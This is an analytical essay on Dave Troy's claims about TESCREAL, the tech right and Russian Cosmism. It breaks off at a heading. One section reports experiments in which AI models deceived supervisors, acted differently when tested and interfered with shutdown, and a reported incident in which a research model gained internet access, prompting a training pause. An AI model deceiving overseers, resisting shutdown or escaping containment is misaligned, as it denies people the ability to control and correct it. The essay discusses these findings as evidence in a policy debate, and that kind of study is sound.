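# Dave Troy on TESCREAL, the Network State and the politics of the tech right

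## Who Dave Troy is and how he traces influence

Dave Troy is an American technology entrepreneur and investigative writer from Baltimore. He writes about what he regards as a campaign against liberal democracy. He argues that it includes three things other writers usually treat separately: Silicon Valley's futurist philosophies, which he groups under the acronym TESCREAL; the Network State, a plan for online communities to buy land and seek diplomatic recognition; and the ambitions of Vladimir Putin's Russia. He sees Elon Musk and Peter Thiel as among the campaign's central figures.

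Both men belong to the tech right, a label for technology founders and investors who back right-wing politics. Others include Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, and David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump. Both sympathisers and critics use the label. In UnHerd (2025), a disappointed former supporter recalled hoping that the tech right would make conservatism smarter, and gave Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation he led in early 2025, as the main sign of its influence. The term describes only a political allegiance. Troy has to show any link between that allegiance and futurist philosophies, because a founder can belong to the tech right without caring about them, and plenty of people who hold them vote the other way.

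### Career and publications

Troy started his first business in 1986, at fourteen. According to Metalocus' profile *Dave Troy*, he founded ToadNet, an internet provider near Baltimore, in 1995 and sold it in 2004. In 2007 he built Twittervision, which plotted tweets on a world map as people posted them. The Museum of Modern Art in New York exhibited it the following year. He founded TEDxMidAtlantic, a regional conference on the TED model, in 2009, and co-founded 410 Labs, which makes the email tool Mailstrom.

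Troy says he began researching threats to democracy in about 2017. For a while he did this alongside his software business, and in an early 2020 interview with Irish Tech News he discussed both his email products and disinformation. He later became a fellow of Future Frontlines, a programme at the Washington think tank New America.

In June 2022 The Washington Spectator, a small political magazine, published Troy's long investigation *Paranoia on Parade*, which traces the networks behind the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021 back to opponents of the New Deal in the 1930s. That October he began a column for the magazine, "The Wide Angle", which seems to have lapsed. In late November 2026 the latest column on the magazine's list was from 28 February 2025, although Troy still describes it as monthly on the about page of America 2.0, the subscription-funded newsletter he owns.

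He now publishes in the newsletter, which runs on the platform Ghost, and his Substack account only repeats its articles. In 2026 the newsletter has covered Donald Trump, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie and government disclosures about UFOs. In September he published *The America 2.0 Reading List* there, which grew out of a handout for a workshop he led in 2019. He also still hosts a podcast, *Dave Troy Presents*. In October, in *Nerd Reich Redux with Gil Durán* (2026), he interviewed Durán, whose bestselling book is about what its subtitle calls "Silicon Valley Fascism".

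### From maps to columns

Troy's method began with data. His PeopleMaps project grouped a city's Twitter users by whom they followed and talked to, according to TED, and local collaborators then worked out what each cluster talked about. Troy (2014), in *Social maps that reveal a city's intersections — and separations*, explained that each dot on a map is a person, each line is a relationship and each colour is a community. Geography plays no part in the layout. On the Baltimore map, the mostly white technology crowd was at one end and mostly black and Latino users were at the other, and only sport connected them. The Rio de Janeiro map was far more mixed.

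Such a map is good evidence of who talks to whom, because anyone with the same data could redraw it, but it is much poorer evidence of why. Troy was already inferring attitudes from the layout in 2014, when he concluded from the San Francisco map that the city's LGBT community was not getting along well with its "geeks". But a gap between two clusters could reflect indifference just as well as hostility.

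His next step was a theory of what disinformation does to a network. Troy (2021), in *Disinformation and its effects on social capital networks*, a working draft that he has revised up to 2025, treats a culture as a set of people and institutions joined by ties of varying strength. He calls those ties social capital. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. People believe largely what those around them believe, and membership of a group becomes part of who they are. Giving up a belief can therefore cost a person their friends.
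2. Disinformation acts on the ties. Someone who takes up the QAnon conspiracy theory drifts away from family and old friends and acquires new companions who share it.
3. Repeated often enough, this produces what Troy calls a cult, with or without a leader: a group with dense ties inside it, few ties to anyone else, and a readiness to break society's norms.
4. A democracy needs ties that cut across groups, so a country made of such cults cannot sustain one.

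On this view, true information can do the same damage as false information if it splits people into camps, and correcting falsehoods comes too late to help. Troy compares fact-checking a radicalised society to pouring water on a forest that has already burnt. His remedies are therefore social, such as a large expansion of national service.

This view has considerable merit. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that officials treat disinformation as a fault in individual reasoning when its roots lie in social alienation and economic abandonment. The weak point in Troy's theory is its first step, that friends shape beliefs. He supports it with homophily, the tendency of people to seek out others like themselves, but that explains how people choose their friends, not how friends change what they believe. Both surely happen. How much each does is an empirical question, and Troy's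 draft cites other people's research without measuring anything new.

If a message matters mainly for whom it brings together, as the theory holds, then an investigator will want to know who else holds a given idea. Troy pursues that question in his columns, which keep the picture of dots and lines but leave out the dataset. In his first *The Wide Angle* column, he wrote that many of his team's stories "derive from empirical network analysis", yet neither that column nor the next gives a sample or a rule for when to connect two dots. A line had a single meaning on the Baltimore map, but in the columns it may stand for a payment, a friendship, a shared enemy or a similar way of thinking.

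In *The Home Front with Reed Galen*, a 2025 interview with a co-founder of the anti-Trump Lincoln Project, Troy described how he traces influence from one network of people to the next. He said the business network around the National Association of Manufacturers launched the John Birch Society, the anti-communist group of the 1950s, and gave rise to the Council for National Policy, a conservative umbrella group founded in 1981. He alleges that the council did most of the planning for January 6, though the House committee that investigated the attack named Trump as the central cause. Troy thinks a grievance about money and government, passed from one generation to the next, connects these groups.

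He extends the same reasoning across borders. He told Galen that networks with the same grievance "have found each other and are working together towards a common ...". This combines three claims, that the networks resent the same thing, that they are in contact and that they cooperate. Evidence for the first is easy to find because people publish their resentments, but it doesn't establish the other two. Troy moves from the first claim to the others very quickly.

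### November 2022 as a single network

Troy's column of 18 November 2022 shows how widely he applies this method. Cryptocurrency prices were collapsing after the failure of the exchange FTX, Russia had given up the Ukrainian city of Kherson, Musk was floundering at Twitter three weeks after buying it, and the Democrats had done unexpectedly well in the midterm elections. Troy wrote in *The Wide Angle* that he had been watching these trends as "a single networked phenomenon", and that they were now moving together towards collapse. He linked them to what he described as an effort by Putin and a network of right-wing libertarians to weaken the dollar, NATO and the European Union. He suggested that crypto might have been part of that effort, and he believed that Musk and his co-investors had bought Twitter to advance it.

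Read loosely, this means only that people Troy distrusts suffered several setbacks in the same month. That is true whether or not a network connects them. The stronger reading is more interesting, but it requires that the people behind each event were pursuing the common aim, that something such as money, instructions or information passed between them, and that a loss in one place caused, or at least worsened, the losses elsewhere.

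Each of the four events had its own immediate causes. FTX fell, Fortune (2022) reported, after news that its sister firm Alameda had $8 billion in liabilities and held much of its assets in FTT, a token issued by FTX. The token's price plunged and customers rushed to withdraw. Russia left Kherson because Ukrainian strikes on the Dnipro crossings had made its troops there very hard to supply. At Twitter, Musk had started selling the blue check mark that used to certify identity, and impersonators bought it. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, linked his approach to his irritation, as a heavy user, with the bots that swarmed around his posts and the journalists who had the old check marks. On the election, *Trump and His Disinfo Brigade Fall Flat*, from GWU's Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, found some truth in three explanations: platforms had improved, voters had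 become harder to fool, and researchers had overrated disinformation all along.

There were some real ties between the four. The day before the vote, the Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin admitted to interfering in American elections. Musk's company SpaceX supplied the Ukrainian army with Starlink satellite internet, and The New Yorker's *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule* recounts outages that hit advancing units that autumn, including around Kherson. Officials told the magazine they believed SpaceX had cut the connection deliberately. Troy's column does not mention these outages, which are a serious matter, but they cannot explain why Russia lost the city, since they hampered the Ukrainians. Crypto was tied to Twitter through the exchange Binance, which put $500 million into Musk's purchase. But Binance was also FTX's great rival, and its founder helped start the run on FTX by announcing that he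 would sell his FTT, so if both exchanges belonged to one network, one member was helping to destroy another.

Troy had warned his readers against premature optimism, and he correctly expected the new Republican House to use the debt ceiling as leverage, though the 2011 standoff was reason enough to expect that. The joint collapse never came, and the trends moved in different directions, as separate trends do. By the end of 2024 bitcoin had passed $100,000 and Trump had won the presidency with Musk's help, while the city of Kherson was still in Ukrainian hands.

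*Sadly, FTX* is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It opens with the same four events from the same fortnight, but describes them as "different spheres in deeply divided narratives" and then turns to the question of what happened at FTX.

### Three grades of link

The links Troy draws are of different kinds, and it helps to sort them. His critics and admirers sometimes treat them all alike, with critics dismissing everything he writes as guilt by association and admirers accepting all of it because parts of it check out.

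| Grade | What establishes it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Documented tie | Records or testimony of money, employment or meetings | That two parties dealt with each other |
| Explicit borrowing | A person cites or credits a source | Where an idea came from |
| Mere resemblance | Two ideas look alike | A question worth investigating |

Musk's leadership of DOGE under Trump is a documented tie. Thiel openly credits the French thinker René Girard, so that link is an explicit borrowing. A citation is also documented, but it connects a person to an idea and doesn't require anyone to have met or paid anyone else. Troy's remark to Galen that the technological singularity and the Second Coming "map onto" the same goals describes a resemblance, which can exist even if believers in one have never heard from believers in the other.

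Even the top grade has limits. When *The Bulwark* ran a negative review of Durán's book, Durán pointed out, according to Troy, that the reviewer was a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Readers may well want to know about that affiliation, but it doesn't rebut anything in the review.

The difficulty is larger when a conclusion depends on a chain of links. If a chain has five independent links, each with a 70% chance of being sound, the chance that all five are sound is about 17% (0.7⁵). Adding a sixth uncertain link makes the conclusion less likely, even though it adds detail to the story. If the links aren't independent, the figure changes, but it can't be higher than the probability of the least likely link.

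Several separate clues to the same link can make it much more likely. If a tie between two people starts at odds of one to nine, and two independent clues are each three times as likely if the tie is real as if it isn't, the odds become even. A defender of Troy could fairly say that much of his work gathers clues this way. But the clues have to be independent, and they have to be more likely if the tie is real. Libertarians distrusted central banks long before Putin came to power and would still do so without him, so finding another libertarian who distrusts them is almost no evidence of a link to Moscow.

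True connections can also add up to a false conclusion. In the same weeks of 2022, commentators on the American right developed their own theory about FTX, Ukraine and the midterms, falsely claiming that American aid to Ukraine had passed through FTX into Democratic campaigns. The United States was sending aid to Ukraine, FTX had helped Ukraine convert crypto donations into ordinary money, and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the largest donors to the Democrats. But nobody had shown that the same money was involved in all three.

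Chains like this are also easy to find. Troy's working paper points out that 50 people make 1,225 pairs. A thousand people make 499,500, and an investigator who counts payments, friendships and similar opinions all as links will find a chain between almost any two of them.

Troy defends his approach by arguing that specialists miss whatever falls between their subjects. Journalists "have beats and write the stories they are expected to write", he wrote in his February 2025 column. He has a point, and Musk is the best example. In 2022 defence correspondents covered Starlink, business reporters covered Tesla and media reporters covered Twitter, so a reader of any one of them could easily miss how much power Musk was accumulating. By that October, Troy was writing about Musk as a force in world politics. He also called Musk a "proxy voice for the Kremlin", which is a far bigger claim. The later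 Wall Street Journal report of contacts between Musk and Putin, discussed in emptywheel's *If Putin Is Running Musk, Trump Should Be Terrified*, does not establish it.

Reporters can work across beats and still rely on records. In *AIPAC, AI, Crypto and Gambling Are Hiding Their Big Election Spends* (2026), The Intercept's journalists linked the AI and crypto industries to that year's midterm campaigns through the front groups that spent the money.

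## The TESCREAL essay and its case against AI alarm

In *Understanding TESCREAL*, a 2023 Washington Spectator column, Troy argued that seven philosophies about the future of humanity and machines were merging with right-wing politics. He also argued that people who held them were using fear of artificial intelligence to push for sweeping policies.

### Where the acronym came from

Troy took the word "TESCREAL" from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She now runs a research institute, DAIR. Torres is a philosopher who told R. U. Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that their first reaction to transhumanism, in the mid-2000s, was "really critical". Torres later spent about a decade in the movement before turning against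 it.

Torres proposed the acronym to avoid listing every movement a person was tied to. Gebru and Torres were writing a paper on why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can match people at any mental task, and they kept finding the same people under different labels. At a 2023 Truthdig event, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave the example of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a technological singularity, has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. First Monday published the paper in 2024, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, so Troy was using the word about a year earlier.

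Torres explained each letter in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), and Troy's definitions don't always match.

| Ideology | Gebru and Torres | Troy |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Re-engineering people into superior "posthumans"; the backbone of the bundle | Merging biology with technology to evolve the species |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s | The belief that humans can counter entropy and so live much longer |
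| Singularitarianism | The belief that self-improving AI will help bring about utopia | The belief that technology will start to design itself and accelerate |
| Cosmism | Ben Goertzel's 2010 programme of uploading minds and re-engineering the universe | The Russian Cosmism of Fyodorov, Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky |
| Rationalism | The community around the website LessWrong | The philosophical doctrine that knowledge rests on reason, and the communities it "spawned" |
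| Effective altruism | Optimising one's morality by calculation | Philanthropy judged by efficiency and outcomes |
| Longtermism | The view that the far future matters most, because most people will live then | Maximising future "intelligences" in the universe |

Troy and Torres differ most on cosmism. Torres said at the event that the idea goes back to nineteenth-century Russia but that "we're really focused on the modern form", which is Goertzel's. Troy means the Russian original, and his claims about Moscow depend on it. Cosmism is also the easiest part of the bundle to drop. The blogger Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, treats it as a near-synonym of extropianism and jokes that without it the letters would spell REALEST.

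Gebru's main point was about eugenics. She and Torres argue that the wish to build AGI descends from the eugenics movement, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who championed transhumanism in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Troy's column covers this in one sentence, which says that "some suggest" a likeness to eugenics and others reject it. He gave the subject more time on his podcast. In Metacast's *Understanding TESCREAL with Dr. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres* (2023), a 95-minute episode from that June, he hosted both of them to trace the ideas back to eugenics and suggest other ways of looking at AI's problems. Torres had also been on the show the year before.

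### Troy's argument

Troy wrote the column as a guided tour of strange beliefs, so the argument is easy to lose among the computers the size of planets. It runs as follows:

1. The seven ideologies overlap in their history and ideas.
2. Their proponents share an authoritarian "ends justify the means" outlook. They believe that anyone who resists their demands will extinguish billions of potential future beings.
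3. Their fear of superintelligent machines comes from science fiction, and from a "hierarchical and zero-sum" view in which a more intelligent being may wipe out a less intelligent one.
4. No empirical evidence supports that fear.
5. Therefore the biggest risk AI poses at present is that alarmists will use fear of it as a "cudgel" to force through sweeping policy reforms, which the public should resist.

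Troy admitted that combining so many ideologies might seem "dangerously reductive", but he thought the division of the world into Eurasian and Atlanticist camps justified it. He also wrote that "countless well-meaning people" use technology and reason to improve the world. When a reader commented that Silicon Valley's politics had a longer and darker history, Troy agreed that the place was a complex mix of libertarianism and idealism, and said his word limit had kept him from including more nuance.

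Even if the fear of superintelligence is baseless, these premises are not enough to show that frightened reformers are a bigger danger than everything else AI does. Gebru, whose acronym Troy is using, would not accept that conclusion. At the Truthdig event she listed the harms she thought policy should address: low pay for workers who filter violent text, machine-written material that pollutes public information, and false arrests after face recognition fails. She wants stricter rules for AI companies and objects that the alarmists draw attention away from those rules.

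The claim about science fiction is little evidence for or against AI risk. Spaceflight also owed a good deal to novels, and the mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in a scholarly article in 1965. The standard argument for AI risk is that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. As Brennan describes the worry, a machine with the wrong goals may drive humans extinct so that they can't turn it off. The argument assumes a very capable machine with goals of its own, but not that the clever naturally exterminate the stupid or that some beings are worth more than others.

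Troy's argument is stronger if he means that the alarmists treat intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Globaia's guide quotes four definitions of AGI from people in the field, and each describes a different machine. One definition requires only that the machine outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while another requires it to have "worries" and "feelings".

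### Yudkowsky, Tegmark and LessWrong

Troy's two examples of alarmists are Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher. He wrote that Yudkowsky thinks "we should bomb data centers" to stop AI's advance.

Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which Time published in 2023, is mostly about a treaty. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs that would bind governments and armies as well as companies. States would track every specialised chip sold and lower the legal limit on computing power over the years. If a country built a "rogue datacenter" anyway, airstrikes would enforce the ban. Troy leaves out the treaty, so his account doesn't distinguish a policy that governments adopt together from a call for someone to start bombing.

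Still, the article is hardly milder than his summary. Some of Yudkowsky's sympathisers describe the proposal as an enforceable international treaty, but a reader in a forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* correctly objected that it would also allow attacks on countries that had never signed. Yudkowsky also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. Brennan replies that governments have made such calculations since 1945, and that arming Ukraine also carried some risk of nuclear war. Brennan adds that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research too, and asks how anyone would enforce it without threatening force.

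Tegmark asked for much less than Yudkowsky did. Troy wrote that Tegmark had called for "halting AI development". In fact, the open letter that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Work on less powerful systems could continue. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatures, including Elon Musk's and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's. Yudkowsky, who wanted a pause of decades, did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Troy's column does not make the difference between the two men's positions clear.

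Troy makes a plainer mistake when he claims that LessWrong's rationalism descends from the philosophical school of the same name. Philosophical rationalists such as Descartes and Leibniz held that reason can reach important truths without the help of the senses. LessWrong's rationalists study probability and cognitive bias in order to judge evidence better, which puts them closer to the empiricists who opposed Descartes. Troy's conclusion doesn't depend on this mistake, but his method of connecting dots makes such false links too easy to draw.

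### Future lives and present means

The column's most serious charge is that these people think the ends justify the means, and there is arithmetic to support it. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, cutting the risk of human extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Someone who took that calculation at face value could justify almost anything. Torres says they left longtermism partly because they had read about utopian movements that turned violent. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres wrote that nobody in the bundle had been calling for preemptive violence in 2021, but that by 2023 the worry was "no longer hypothetical".

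Torres's strongest evidence is Yudkowsky's answer when asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He said that enough people should survive to form a viable population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He appears willing to sacrifice present people for future ones.

Brennan defends longtermists by saying that they treat such sums as a paradox, and that some of their own philosophers look for the flaw in them. Members of these movements talk of "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following an argument when it demands something monstrous. Brennan admits that they find it embarrassingly hard to say where that point is. Some effective altruists concede more. One wrote, in an online discussion of the acronym, that the movement's usual moral theories could justify atrocities in imagined cases, and that this was a genuine problem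 for them.

But alarm about AI doesn't depend on any of this. A one-in-ten chance of killing everyone alive means 800 million expected deaths, without counting future people. In his Time article, Yudkowsky argues mainly in these terms, writing about children who are alive today. Brennan concludes that people who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, people who don't think so worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That overstates things, since philosophy affects how much risk a person will accept, but Brennan is right on the main point. Troy and the people he criticises disagree chiefly on a factual question, whether the danger is real.

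### Replies to the acronym

Most of the replies criticize Gebru and Torres. Brennan's, one of the most detailed, never mentions Troy, so it applies to his column only where he relies on the acronym.

The sharpest reply from the left came in 2023 from James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they share some of the critics' objections to these philosophies, and certainly to the Silicon Valley elite. But they object to the theory that the philosophies form a toxic bundle binding companies, universities and charities together, which they call a conspiracy framework. They argue that critics ignore the progressive wing of each philosophy, and that condemning them all makes it harder for the left to think about new technology at all. Hughes and Sennesh were still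 discussing the acronym's flaws, along with the limits of "bourgeois futurism", in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) is a problem for Troy's argument because it defends a democratic transhumanism with a strong welfare state. Troy wrote that TESCREAL ideologies "tend to advance an illiberal agenda". A claim about what a group tends to do needs some count of its members, and Troy doesn't attempt one. He opens with two men as signs of the drift to the right, though one of them, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a Democratic donor.

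Some effective altruists objected to the essay by Hughes and Sennesh. One wrote that its accusation of conspiracy theory was in bad faith, because putting people in an unflattering category is ordinary politics. This commenter thought cosmism a stretch but said that the other labels plainly overlapped, that all of them fitted Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and that support for "liberal eugenics" was common in these circles. As proof, the commenter said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had a whole chapter on selective breeding, but others checked the book and found only one paragraph, which notes the political and moral hurdles. Another participant agreed that the bundle was real and thought it mostly good.

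*The Great Idolatry* applies the same method to TESCREAL's critics. It traces their hostility back through aristocratic opponents of the French Revolution to Catholic and Anglican attacks on Calvinism, and labels the result R9PRESENTATIONALism, an even worse acronym than TESCREAL. When it appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked whether it was satire, and another called the acronym absurd but found the post serious in tone. Its pseudonymous author admits in the essay to not being an expert. The essay covers far too much ground to be convincing as history, but it works much better as a demonstration that anyone with enough patience can find a disreputable ancestor for a set of ideas. Descent from royalist pamphleteers obviously doesn't discredit Gebru, so descent from eugenicists shouldn't discredit AI safety either.

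### The evidence since 2023

Troy's case therefore depends on his statement that there is "no empirical evidence" for the fears. This is still true if he meant that no machine has ever tried to exterminate humanity, but that evidence would come too late to act on. If he meant that nothing we have observed makes such a disaster more likely, the statement was already too strong in 2023, when researchers had recorded many small systems exploiting loopholes in the goals their designers gave them, and it is untenable now.

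Researchers inside and outside the AI companies have since published experiments in which models deceived their supervisors, behaved differently when they appeared to recognise a test, or interfered with attempts to shut them down. Many of these experiments used artificial scenarios that almost invited bad behaviour. A sceptic can say that the models were imitating the rogue machines in the stories they were trained on, which would make Troy's remark about science fiction newly relevant. That explanation would not be very reassuring, because a model with access to real computers can do damage even if it is only imitating a story.

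Outside the laboratory exercise, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, as it disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now runs frontier training without a live connection, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

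A sceptic like Gebru would scrutinise the source. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of safety to evade accountability, and a company that describes its product as barely containable is also advertising how powerful it is. But the company stopped work on its best models for eleven days, which is a lot to give up for publicity. The incident and the experiments support the early steps of the argument for AI risk, that capable systems do things their makers did not intend and can be hard to contain. They don't establish the last step, that such a system could defeat humanity. People can reasonably doubt that step, but they can no longer dismiss the subject.

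### Safety advocates against the tech right

By June 2023, Marc Andreessen had embraced the TESCREAL label. Truthdig reported that his Twitter profile described him for a while as a "TESCREAList" and an AI accelerationist, someone who wants the technology built as fast as possible. He put the probability of doom very low and called developing AI a moral obligation, whereas Yudkowsky thinks developing it will kill everyone. Torres places the two men in different camps within one worldview, and DAIR's page quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists' and accelerationists' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

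Their policies are opposites, which matters because Troy's conclusion is about policy. He told readers to resist sweeping reforms based on fear of AI. The accelerationists also opposed such reforms, so Troy ended a column about the dangers of Silicon Valley's rightward turn by agreeing with Andreessen on regulation.

The dispute has since moved to Washington. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation that would require outside testing of advanced models and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry writes the rules to suit itself. Like Troy, Sacks says that people are using fear of AI to get policies they want for other reasons, though he blames commercial interest rather than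 ideology. Sacks is himself a leading member of the tech right, and Amodei shares the alarm that Troy was criticising.

Musk doesn't fit neatly on one side. He had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September 2026, according to the same Axios report. He had also signed the pause letter in 2023, then launched his own AI company within months. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that Musk predicts an apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading laboratory.

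Troy's defenders can answer that the two camps share an origin even if they now disagree about policy, and there is evidence for this. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's research institute, according to Globaia's account of the 2024 paper. Thiel and Musk were both early backers of the AI company DeepMind, and Bankman-Fried's firms put $500 million into Anthropic. These ties are much better documented than most of the connections in Troy's columns, and they show that the two camps developed with some of the same money.

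Brennan also grants the common origin. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very soon and that intelligent life should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and equal laws. But someone who knew only these shared assumptions would not know what Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about.

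## Russian ideas, the dollar and the claim of a shared aim with Moscow

Troy thinks that Silicon Valley's futurists and Russia's rulers want much the same future, and that Elon Musk is the main link between them. He made the case most fully in *Elon Musk* (2024), an article for the British newspaper Byline Times. He recalled arguing there in November 2022 that Musk was becoming a "geopolitical propagandist" in common cause with Putin, and said that events appeared to have proved him right. His argument has five steps:

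1. Russian Cosmism, a school of thought that gives humanity the task of settling space and overcoming death, is central to Russian nationalism.
2. In 2000 Putin made a Cosmist idea, the noosphere, the basis of his policy.
3. Musk quotes a leading Cosmist and wants to extend consciousness to the stars.
4. Musk also takes Putin's side on politics, culture and the dollar.
5. Musk and Putin therefore share a project.

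Troy's usual word for this relationship is "aligned". Even if the first four steps were all true, they would show only agreement, not cooperation.

### Cosmism and the noosphere

Cosmism began with Nikolai Fyodorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903. He taught that science must one day resurrect everyone who has ever died, and that people must settle other planets because the Earth couldn't hold them all. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a teacher in the provincial town of Kaluga, published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903. He also believed that every atom has a mind. The Soviet state made him a hero. He always denied that Fyodorov had influenced his work, but historians now usually treat the two men together.

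For the first step, Troy relies on Marlene Laruelle, a scholar of Russian nationalism. He accurately reports that she considers Cosmism fundamental to nationalist thought in Russia since the Soviet collapse. But she sees nationalism mostly as a movement from below, which the Kremlin sometimes borrows from and sometimes represses, and she denies that the Russian state itself is nationalist. She also objects to treating illiberal politics in the West as a by-product of Putin's ideology, because this mistakes convergence for influence and ignores the West's own illiberal traditions. Troy's main authority on Cosmism thus warns against the inference he draws from it, although she wrote before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the Russian state has become more ideological since.

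The concept of the noosphere emerged in Paris in the 1920s, where the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky exchanged ideas with the philosopher Édouard Le Roy and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Oldfield and Shaw (2006), in *V.I. Vernadsky and the noosphere concept*, explain that Vernadsky used the term for a stage in the Earth's evolution at which scientific thought becomes a geological force. He thought this stage would arrive whether or not anyone wanted it, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution had prepared it. Shortly before his death in 1945, he wrote that "our democratic ideals" were in harmony with the laws of nature.

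Troy wrote that Putin announced at the 2000 Asia-Pacific summit in Brunei that the noosphere would form the basis of his policy agenda. Putin actually made a much smaller claim, calling the noosphere the "foundation of the concept of sustainable development", according to Victoria Myznikova's history of the term for the Environment & Society Portal. A 1996 decree under Boris Yeltsin had already connected the noosphere with sustainable development. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Diplomacy*, written at the time, described Putin's message on that trip as an offer to Asia that Russia would be a bridge between East and West and supply natural resources and know-how.

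Oldfield and Shaw suspect that Russian officials cared less about Vernadsky's ideas than about improving the country's environmental image abroad. Myznikova found that the word then largely disappeared from policy documents until it returned in a draft technology strategy in 2022. Troy's second step is therefore wrong as he states it.

Troy's better evidence is Anton Vaino, one of the most powerful officials in Russia, who became Putin's chief of staff in 2016 (Troy gives 2017). In a 2012 article, Vaino explicitly borrowed the idea of the noosphere, describing a "nooscope" that would register changes in it. Myznikova also notes that since his appointment Russian climate programmes have emphasised home-grown environmental monitoring, which Vaino's article had compared to the device. If the noosphere has shaped Russian policy, it has probably done so in environmental monitoring, which is far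 narrower than a plan for the world.

### Musk and the Cosmists

Musk often quotes Tsiolkovsky's remark that the Earth is the cradle of humanity but people cannot stay in it forever. This too is an explicit borrowing, but only of one sentence, which is among the most familiar in spaceflight. Engineers and science-fiction readers all over the world repeat it without having heard of Fyodorov. Anyone who builds rockets also uses Tsiolkovsky's equation. Musk has credited Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels with inspiring SpaceX. Unlike Fyodorov, he does not propose to raise the dead, and he usually argues that a city on Mars would preserve civilisation if disaster struck the Earth.

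The talk of carrying consciousness to the stars only resembles Russian ideas. Troy's suggestion that SpaceX's Starlink network is "perhaps the nearest physical manifestation of the Noosphere yet" also shows only a resemblance. Troy describes the noosphere as a conscious Earth, which is closer to Teilhard's idea than to Vernadsky's, and Teilhard's version reached the West without Moscow's help. Oldfield and Shaw mention that advocates of a "global society" adopted it and that people later associated it with the internet.

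Troy's claim that transhumanism has Russian origins has some support. New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* also traces it to a nineteenth-century Russian. But descent from Russian ideas proves as little as descent from eugenics does, and by "cosmism" Gebru and Torres meant Goertzel's modern version.

In his TESCREAL column, Troy went further and called the whole bundle "integral to the Eurasianist worldview". Eurasianism is the doctrine that Russia leads a separate civilisation opposed to the liberal, Atlantic West. Russian émigrés founded it in the 1920s, and followers of Fyodorov influenced its left wing, so Cosmism and Eurasianism are historically connected. Troy doesn't show a connection between Eurasianism and the bundle's Californian movements. Alexander Dugin, the best-known living Eurasianist, regards transhumanism as the last stage of the liberalism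 he wants to defeat.

Troy's best reply is that Western readers project their own ideas of power onto Russia and then dismiss Russian ideas as "crazy". He is right that strangeness is a poor reason to ignore a belief, but taking today's Cosmists seriously makes his case harder to make. The Izborsky Club, an anti-Western group of about 50 academics, politicians, clerics and others, claims the Cosmist legacy and receives some funding from the presidential administration. According to The Conversation's *Russian Cosmism: a national mythology against transhumanism*, its members want Russia to set its own "technocratic mythology" against a Western model that they roughly identify with transhumanism. The Russian journal article *Russian cosmism and transhumanism* likewise presents Cosmism as the alternative to replacing the human body with a cyborg's. These writers see Silicon Valley's futurism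 as a rival, and Musk, whose company Neuralink puts computer chips in people's brains, is a good example of what they oppose.

### Contacts with the Kremlin

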